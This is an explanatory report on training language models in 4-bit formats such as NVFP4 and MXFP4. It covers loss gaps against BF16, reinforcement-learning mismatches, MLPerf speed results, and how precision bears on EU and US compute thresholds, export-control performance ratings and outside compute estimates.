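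To see which techniques mattered, Nvidia went back to a checkpoint at 3.43 trillion tokens, removed one technique at a time and continued training. Removing any one of stochastic rounding, the Hadamard transforms or the square weight blocks made the loss worse. The main run had kept ten blocks in BF16, but training remained stable with only the model's last four blocks in BF16, so more of the model could probably have used 4 bits. Some effects appeared only in the larger model. Random sign flips, for example, helped it but made no difference to the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

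Finishing in higher precision closed most of the gap in loss between NVFP4 and the FP8 baseline. When Nvidia switched to BF16 at 8.2 trillion tokens, just before the learning rate began to fall substantially, the final loss matched the baseline. Switching only the forward pass cut the gap from 1.5 to 0.5 percent and put about 6 percent of the run's total computation in BF16. Switching only the backward pass did not reduce the gap. Most of the remaining gap therefore came from rounding in the forward pass, at least once the recipe had dealt with bias in the gradients.

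### NVFP4 and MXFP4 in training

Nvidia also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens in BF16, NVFP4 and MXFP4. Both 4-bit runs used the same recipe, except that the Hadamard transforms for MXFP4 were 32 × 32 to fit its longer blocks. Compared with the BF16 run, loss was about 1.5 percent higher with NVFP4 and 2.5 percent higher with MXFP4.

To make up the difference of one percentage point, MXFP4 needed 1.36 trillion tokens to reach the loss that NVFP4 reached with 1 trillion. Since the two formats have the same peak rate on Blackwell, 36 percent more tokens means roughly 36 percent more training time. The figure comes from one model size and one recipe, which Nvidia had developed for its own format, and the paper calls for scaling studies at other sizes and token counts.

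### "16-bit precision" and "4-bit speed"

In August 2025, Nvidia promoted the format in a post titled *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-bit*. The pretraining paper does not establish either the precision claim or the speed and efficiency claim. The 12-billion-parameter run was compared with an FP8 baseline. The 8-billion-parameter run was compared with a BF16 baseline, and its final loss was about 1.5 percent higher. Benchmark scores close to the baseline's are good evidence that the loss gap did little practical damage, but they do not show that the precision is equal.

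The paper focuses on the training method and does not measure runtime. Much of the computation stayed in BF16 or FP32, including attention, the embeddings, the output layer, normalization and the nonlinear functions between layers. In the linear layers, 16 percent of the work also stayed in BF16. If the rest ran four times as fast, the linear layers would take 0.16 + 0.84 ÷ 4 = 0.37 of their original time, a speedup of 2.7. Rounding, transforms and attention would make the overall speedup smaller.

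The memory savings are smaller too. Training keeps a master copy of every weight in FP32, because many updates are too small to register in a shorter format. The accumulated gradients and the optimizer's two running averages for each weight are also in FP32. Together these take 128 bits per weight, and the NVFP4 copy adds only 4.5.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra

In June 2026, Nvidia applied the recipe to a much larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, that was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers in higher precision, along with the embeddings, the attention projections, the Mamba output projections and several smaller parts.

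A second full run in BF16 would have been extremely expensive, so Nvidia branched off the NVFP4 run at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens. It switched each checkpoint entirely to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens alongside the NVFP4 run.

| Branch started at | Gap over first 5 billion tokens | Gap over last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
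| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

The average gap was below 0.4 percent, much smaller than in the 12-billion-parameter run, but the two are not directly comparable. Each BF16 branch started from weights already trained in NVFP4 and lasted less than 0.4 percent of the full run, so a gap had little time to develop. Nvidia treats the branches as a proxy for high-precision training because, in its earlier work, a late switch to BF16 had recovered most of the loss. Still, the gap was growing in two of the three branches. The branches also seem to have missed the phase of falling learning rates, when the gap had widened before.

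Training was diverging in both the BF16 and NVFP4 versions by then, and their losses moved closer together as both got worse, so the 0.03 percent figure is not a sign of better precision.

Ultra's training went wrong twice. The loss first diverged at around 8 trillion tokens, after Nvidia had started summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to save communication time. Some contributions were too small to change the sum with BF16's 7 mantissa bits. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint and switching back to FP32 fixed the problem, which was unrelated to the 4-bit layers.

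Nvidia never found the cause of the other divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 did not stop it, which is evidence against 4-bit rounding as the immediate cause. But 4-bit training could still have done slower damage over the preceding trillions of tokens, since the BF16 branch started from the weights it produced. Activations in the early layers had begun to grow abnormally at about 7.5 trillion tokens. Returning to the 15-trillion-token checkpoint and lowering the learning rate early did help, and Nvidia shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens as a result.

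### Comparing recipes over a trillion tokens

More direct comparisons with BF16 exist for smaller models. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues from Nvidia, Red Hat and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each, with full BF16 baselines. With their best recipe, Mosaic, the final loss was just under 0.81 percent higher than with BF16 for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and just under 1.2 percent higher for an ordinary model with 8 billion. These gaps were 0.36 and 0.24 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's 2025 recipe. Repeated runs differed by about 0.06 percent or less in training loss, so chance variation is unlikely to explain the improvements.

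Mosaic drops the square weight blocks. It rounds weights in ordinary blocks of 16 for the forward pass, then converts those rounded weights back and rounds them again for the backward pass, in blocks that run in the other direction. The two versions are no longer identical, but each fits its scale better. Mosaic also applies larger Hadamard transforms to both backward multiplications and uses Four Over Six to choose scales for weights and activations.

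For gradients, Mosaic replaces stochastic rounding with MS-EDEN, which rotates the values at random, rounds them, and then adjusts each block's scale to correct the average. Like stochastic rounding, MS-EDEN is unbiased, but it has less error. Introducing MS-EDEN together with Four Over Six in the backward pass gave the largest single gain.

Even with the Mosaic recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens when every linear layer was in NVFP4. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues note that a close variant of the recipe had worked without any high-precision layers on small models over short runs. The failure appears only with larger models and more training data.

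Short tests can also be misleading about which recipe is best. The ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. A short run can reveal that a recipe fails quickly, but many published 4-bit methods have only been tried at small scale, so their reported advantages may not last.

The lower loss had little visible effect on benchmark scores. Most differences between Mosaic and the 2025 recipe were within the range of three repeated runs. On the 30-billion-parameter model, MMLU rose from 67.5 to 68.4, slightly more than noise would explain, but the averages for mathematics, coding and common sense were all a little lower.

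### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a sampler runs the model to generate practice answers, called rollouts. A learner then runs the model again to recompute the probability of each token, and updates the weights to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The sampler and learner usually run on different software, which adds and rounds numbers differently, so they compute different probabilities even with identical weights.

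Four-bit arithmetic makes the disagreement worse. *miniTE* (2026), from InfiX.ai and Nvidia, measured it on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with the weights frozen. The most mismatched 1 percent of tokens had probabilities that differed by a factor of at least 1.14 in BF16 and at least 1.34 in NVFP4. Making both programs choose the same experts did not remove the differences.

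*QeRL* (2025), an early attempt, avoided part of the problem by storing only the weights in NVFP4 and training small add-on matrices in higher precision. As *QUADS* (2026) points out, it kept the activations in BF16 and so never used the chip's 4-bit arithmetic. Later teams have rounded both weights and activations. An experiment with a different 4-bit format suggests that matching the precision of the learner and the sampler matters more than raising the precision of one. In *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), moving the learner back to higher precision while the sampler stayed in 4 bits gave worse results than running both in 4 bits.

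Training in NVFP4 can reach the same reward as BF16. In a small GSM8K test in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), an NVFP4 learner matched BF16's reward of about 0.95, with rollouts in BF16 or FP8. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) also found closely overlapping reward curves on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and shorter rollout times. But performance drops more on harder tests after training. The miniTE experiments trained the same model on mathematics problems for about 1,000 steps, with 4-bit forward passes in the expert layers and BF16 backward passes in miniTE's own version.

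| Test | BF16 | Standard NVFP4 | miniTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 41.11 | 26.67 | 36.67 |
| AIME 2025 | 31.11 | 20.56 | 24.44 |
| MATH-500 | 90.05 | 86.90 | 87.45 |
| GSM8K | 93.57 | 94.71 | 94.79 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 38.36 | 43.99 | 38.40 |
| Average | 58.84 | 54.57 | 56.35 |

Standard NVFP4 finished 4.27 points behind BF16 on average, and miniTE finished 2.49 points behind. These averages understate the loss in mathematical ability, which the training targeted, because standard NVFP4 happened to do well on IFEval. On the four mathematics tests alone, the gaps were 6.8 and 3.1 points. GSM8K showed no loss, which makes it a poor test for detecting the loss. Each configuration had only one training run.

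*miniTE* gives each token's activations their own outer scale, so a token's rounding no longer depends on which other tokens share its batch. It also combines several of the steps that prepare numbers for multiplication. With these changes, the learner ran 1.39 times as fast as in BF16. Standard NVFP4 was about 5 percent slower than BF16 because preparing the 4-bit inputs took more time than the faster arithmetic saved.

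*TRIAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the learning rule instead of the arithmetic. Suppose the learner gives a token a lower probability than the sampler did. If the token belongs to a bad answer, the update lowers its probability further and widens the gap. If it belongs to a good answer, the update raises its probability and narrows the gap. The size of the gap therefore does not show whether it will grow.

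In unmodified NVFP4 runs, updates that pushed low probabilities lower became increasingly common relative to those that pushed high probabilities higher. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the ratio rose from 1.02 to 2.32 while at least 83 percent of tokens still had only tiny mismatches. The mismatch then grew sharply. TRIAGE finds short stretches of text where these mismatches cluster and weakens only the updates that would widen them. Later in training, it also raises the learner's probabilities on good answers. Li and colleagues report BF16-level results on five mathematics benchmarks, with rollouts up to 2.3 times as fast and the whole training loop up to 1.3 times as fast. The benchmarks cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether the method also works for coding or long agent tasks.

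### Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines Lab used a more cautious mix of formats for Inkling 2 Small, which it described in November 2026. Only the forward pass of the expert layers runs in NVFP4. The backward pass uses MXFP8 with stochastic rounding, because the company considers bias the main danger there. Nvidia's experiments had traced most of the loss gap to the forward pass, so this mix keeps the larger source of error in exchange for a model that learns to work with 4-bit rounding from the start. The formats stay the same from the beginning of pretraining to the last rollout, and the finished model needs no separate calibration.

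In its largest jobs, Thinking Machines Lab measured speedups of 8 percent in pretraining and 20 percent in reinforcement learning, compared with using MXFP8 throughout. On the GB300 chips it used, NVFP4 has three times the peak rate of MXFP8, but the lab used NVFP4 only in the forward pass, which accounts for one of the three matrix multiplications in each layer. Even if training consisted only of expert layers running at peak rates, it would take 2/3 + 1/9, or 7/9, of the original time, a speedup of 29 percent. Faster arithmetic also made communication between GPUs a bottleneck, which the company eased by sending the data in fewer bits. Reinforcement learning speeds up more because generating rollouts uses only forward passes, and 4-bit weights also load faster.

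## What does 4-bit training do to compute estimates and legal thresholds?

Training a model in NVFP4 takes about as many operations as training it in BF16, but fewer GPU-hours, and the model usually ends up with a slightly higher loss. The European Commission counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, and California's and New York's laws on large models don't distinguish between them either. US export controls do distinguish between them, because they multiply a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation. Precision causes the most trouble for outsiders who estimate training compute from chip use, since they often don't know which format was used.

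### Operations, chip time and effective compute

Training compute is the number of operations in a training run. Each token passes through three matrix multiplications per layer, and each of those takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so for an ordinary language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula for training compute does not include the number of bits, but the number of bits affects both chip time and effective compute. Chip time is training compute divided by the rate the chips actually achieve, and effective compute is training compute adjusted for how much capability each operation yields. If a 4-bit run needs 13 percent more tokens than a BF16 run to reach the same loss, each of its operations is worth 1 ÷ 1.13, or about 0.88, of a BF16 operation. A 4-bit run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then have an effective compute of about 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

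### Measured training speed

The second column below lists the rates Nvidia published in a comparison of training formats. The other columns give the GPU-hours needed at those rates to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in EU law, and 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in US state law.

| Format | TeraFLOP per second per GPU | GPU-hours for 10²⁵ FLOP | GPU-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,165 | 2.4 million | 24 million |
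| MXFP8 | 1,540 | 1.8 million | 18 million |
| NVFP4 | 1,850 | 1.5 million | 15 million |

Nvidia doesn't name the chip or the model in its table of rates, but the experiments in the same post used B200 GPUs and models with 8 billion parameters. The NVFP4 run kept the last four blocks of layers in BF16. Its lower memory use allowed each GPU to process four sequences at a time instead of two, so some of the gain comes from the larger batch.

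NVFP4 was 1.59 times as fast as BF16 and 1.2 times as fast as MXFP8. The B200's peak rate is four times as high in NVFP4 as in BF16, so the share of peak that the NVFP4 run achieved was only about two fifths of the BF16 run's.

Software improvements can raise training speed as much as a change of format. In three months of 2026, Nvidia raised the training speed of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOP per second on each GB300. This 27 percent gain is larger than the gain from MXFP8 to NVFP4 in the table.

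### MLPerf results

MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed level of quality. If a format needs extra tokens to reach that quality, the measured time includes the time spent training on them. This makes MLPerf a better guide to the value of 4-bit training than operations per second alone.

Nvidia made the first 4-bit submissions in November 2025, using NVFP4 in every language model test and FP8 for the last few training steps. On Llama 3.1 405B, performance per Blackwell GPU was 42 percent higher than in the previous round. Nvidia attributes the gain to both NVFP4 and general software improvements, so the format's own share is unknown.

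By June 2026, AMD was submitting MLPerf results in MXFP4. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), which collects participants' statements, AMD reports fine-tuning Llama 2 70B 3.5 times as fast as in its first submission. It had also moved from the MI300X to the newer MI355X, so much of that gain may come from the chip. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes NVFP4 methods for both pretraining and fine-tuning, though Nvidia used MXFP8 for the attention and output layer of DeepSeek-V3.

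Most participants still used more bits. Cisco ran its Nvidia systems in FP8, and Dell described its training as BF16 with FP8 acceleration. *MLPerf Training v6.0*, from the investor newsletter What The Chip Happened, counted 227 results, of which 64 had 4-bit linear layers (39 in NVFP4 and 25 in MXFP4). It also counted 136 results on Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300. Even if all 39 NVFP4 results came from that GPU, the other 97 used a different format, so knowing which chip a developer used is not enough to tell the format.

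Nvidia (2026) reports that in November 2026 its new Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 twice as fast as the same number of GB300s, and were 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast per GPU on the other six tests. Rubin's peak rate is 2.3 times the GB300's in NVFP4 and 3.5 times in 8-bit formats, so the measured gains were again smaller than the gains in peak rate.

MLPerf runs are too short to show whether 4-bit training stays stable. The record run for Llama 3.1 405B in November 2025 took 10 minutes on 5,120 GPUs, or about 850 GPU-hours. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take well over a thousand times as many GPU-hours.

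### The cost in extra tokens

If a 4-bit run needs more tokens to match a BF16 run, it loses some of the time it saved. In Nvidia's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, closing a loss gap of one percentage point took 36 percent more tokens. If that increase compounds, closing a gap of g points multiplies the number of tokens by 1.36 to the power g. The table applies this formula to loss gaps from several published experiments and calculates chip time using the measured speedup of 1.59.

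| Loss gap to BF16 | Experiment | Extra tokens to close it | GPU-hours relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550B | 13% | 0.71 |
| 0.8% | Mosaic recipe, 30B | 28% | 0.81 |
| 1.2% | Mosaic recipe, 8B | 45% | 0.91 |
| 1.5% | Nvidia's 2025 recipe, 8B | 59% | 1.00 |

In the last row, the extra tokens cancel the entire speedup. MXFP8 is closer to NVFP4 in speed, so a gap of only 0.6 points would cancel NVFP4's speedup over it. Finishing in higher precision cut the gap to 0.5 percent in Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run. At that gap, NVFP4 would need only about 17 percent more tokens.

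These are rough extrapolations from a single experiment, which compared two 4-bit formats at one model size. Loss also falls more slowly as training goes on, so closing the same gap probably takes proportionally more tokens in a longer run. The 0.4 percent figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra, measured on short BF16 branches, is also uncertain.

But a small loss gap may make little practical difference. Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens in both formats and ran three comparisons, each with a different combination of model and data. The NVFP4 model's MMLU score was 0.3 points lower in one, 0.1 higher in another and 0.8 lower in the third. Differences that small could easily be noise.

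### The EU threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure, among other duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count these operations, and paragraph 125 requires all of them to be "counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that they will guide its enforcement of the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

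A developer therefore cannot get under the threshold by using fewer bits. If it trains on extra tokens to make up for rounding errors, its FLOP count goes up. But at Nvidia's measured rates, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 37 percent fewer GPU-hours in NVFP4 than in BF16, so the same threshold will cover cheaper training runs as developers move to shorter formats.

The paragraph gives no reason for counting operations equally at different precisions, but a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre does. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations. Both formats are far more precise than NVFP4, so the argument does not necessarily apply to 4-bit training.

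By a rough calculation from the token estimates above, 10²⁵ FLOP in NVFP4 would be equivalent to about 8.8 × 10²⁴ in BF16 if the loss gap is 0.4 percent, and about 6.3 × 10²⁴ if it is 1.5 percent. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 percent, and only the larger of these discounts exceeds that margin. "Marginally" is therefore about right for the best recent recipes but hard to justify for weaker ones. Even so, the error is on the side of caution, because a 4-bit model would reach the threshold at slightly lower capability than a BF16 model.

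Erben and colleagues suggest lowering the 6 in the compute formula to as little as 0.16 for BitNet, a type of model with 1-bit weights that replaces most multiplications with additions. They base this on BitNet's operations using about 38 times less energy. But the formula measures the number of operations, and dropping the multiplication from every multiply-and-add pair would at most halve that number. The Commission did not adopt the idea, and under paragraph 125 an operation that uses less energy still counts in full.

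### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Neither law adjusts the count for precision. California's wording covers 4-bit integer operations, while the EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations. This difference doesn't affect NVFP4, a floating-point format, but it could lead to a dispute if a developer trained a large model in 4-bit integers.

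### Nemotron 3 Ultra against the thresholds

Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's largest published NVFP4 training run, falls below all of these thresholds. Its active parameters and training tokens give:

6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate is about two thirds of the EU threshold and 7 percent of the state thresholds. Adding the 30 percent error margin raises it to 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate covers only pretraining, while the Commission also counts fine-tuning and the generation of any synthetic training data that is not publicly available. Without the error margin, these would have to add 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the pretraining compute, to take the model over 10²⁵.

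Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters in mixture-of-experts models, since the others aren't used to process a given token. Counting all 550 billion parameters by mistake would give 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the correct figure and well over the EU threshold. Any plausible correction for precision would be far smaller than this error.

### Export controls and bit length

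US export controls apply to chips instead of models, and they do take precision into account. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, defines total processing performance (TPP) in entry 3A090 of its control list:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so TPP equals the teraFLOP per second on a chip's data sheet multiplied by the number of bits. The text the bureau adopted in October 2023 uses dense rates. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

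The weighting is based on the idea that halving the bit length usually doubles a chip's speed, which leaves TPP unchanged. This was true of the first Blackwell chips, but Nvidia explains that Blackwell Ultra performs 4-bit operations three times as fast as 8-bit ones. Its TPP is therefore higher when calculated from its NVFP4 speed of 15 petaFLOP per second than from its BF16 or MXFP8 speed.

| Chip | TPP from BF16 | TPP from 8-bit | TPP from 4-bit |
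|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 (per GPU) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| AMD MI455X | 80,000 | 160,800 | 161,200 |

*Calculated from dense peak rates.*

The rule uses 60,000 for the GB300. The choice of format doesn't affect whether the chip needs a license, because the GB300 exceeds the main limit of 4,800 several times over in every format.

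4-bit speed could matter for a weaker chip. In January 2026 the bureau began to consider exports to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. A chip with half the GB300's speed in every format would have a TPP of 20,000 in BF16 or MXFP8 and 30,000 in NVFP4. The highest figure counts, so its 4-bit speed alone would put it over the limit.

### Estimating compute from outside

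A developer that knows its model's size and training data can use the 6 × parameters × tokens formula and ignore precision. Outsiders often have to work from the hardware instead. The Commission's guidelines give the formula:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak rate of each chip and U the utilization, the share of that peak the chips achieved. The peak rate depends on the format. In one worked example, the European Commission assumes a peak of 989 teraFLOP per second and 50 percent utilization for a model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips, which gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That peak is the H100's 16-bit rate. Using the FP8 rate with the same utilization would double the estimate.

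On newer chips the range is much wider. Suppose an analyst learns that a developer used one million GPU-hours on GB300s and assumes 40 percent utilization. The estimate is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the format was BF16, 7.2 × 10²⁴ if it was MXFP8, and 2.2 × 10²⁵ if it was NVFP4. Only the NVFP4 estimate exceeds the EU threshold.

An analyst who knows that a model was trained in NVFP4 can still misestimate the compute by assuming a typical utilization, which Erben and colleagues put at 20 to 60 percent for language models. At the relative speeds Nvidia measured, a run that achieved 40 percent of the peak in BF16 would achieve only about 16 percent in NVFP4, so applying 40 percent to the NVFP4 peak would overstate the training compute by a factor of 2.5. Measured rates are a safer starting point than peak rates because they differ far less between formats. With Nvidia's measured rates, an analyst who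 assumed BF16 when the developer had used NVFP4 would underestimate the compute by 37 percent.

Compute is even harder to estimate for runs that mix formats. The Commission allows a weighted average of peak rates when a developer uses several types of chip, but its formula doesn't cover several formats on the same chip. Inkling 2 Small used NVFP4 only in the forward pass of its expert layers, so at most a third of its matrix operations were in 4 bits. Applying the NVFP4 peak rate to the whole run would therefore use the wrong rate for at least two-thirds of those operations.

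### How quickly developers are adopting 4-bit training

There is little public information about which formats AI models are trained in. For *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), Epoch AI used a language model to search technical reports and code for 837 notable AI models released since 2008, and could identify the training format of only 272, about a third. The search was fairly reliable, with 8 errors in the 194 entries that researchers checked by hand. The main obstacle was that developers of many recent high-profile models had published too little.

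In May 2025, Epoch AI suggested that FP8 could become the standard by around 2028 and that 4-bit training might come later, if developers could make it stable. It based this on the adoption of FP16 and BF16, which had each taken about three years to reach half of new models whose format was known, and up to five years to become the default.

The first large 4-bit runs came sooner than that order implies. Nvidia published its 12-billion-parameter run within months and Nemotron 3 Ultra about a year later, while FP8 was still spreading. But these few early runs don't establish 4-bit training as a standard, and most of the large published ones come from Nvidia, which sells the chips. If 4-bit training takes as long to be adopted as FP16 and BF16 did, counting from 2025, it would become the default around 2030.

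4-bit training may already be more widely used than is publicly known. Epoch AI found that the early models trained in a new format tend to be among those with the most training compute for their year, and the companies that build such models now disclose the least about how they train them.
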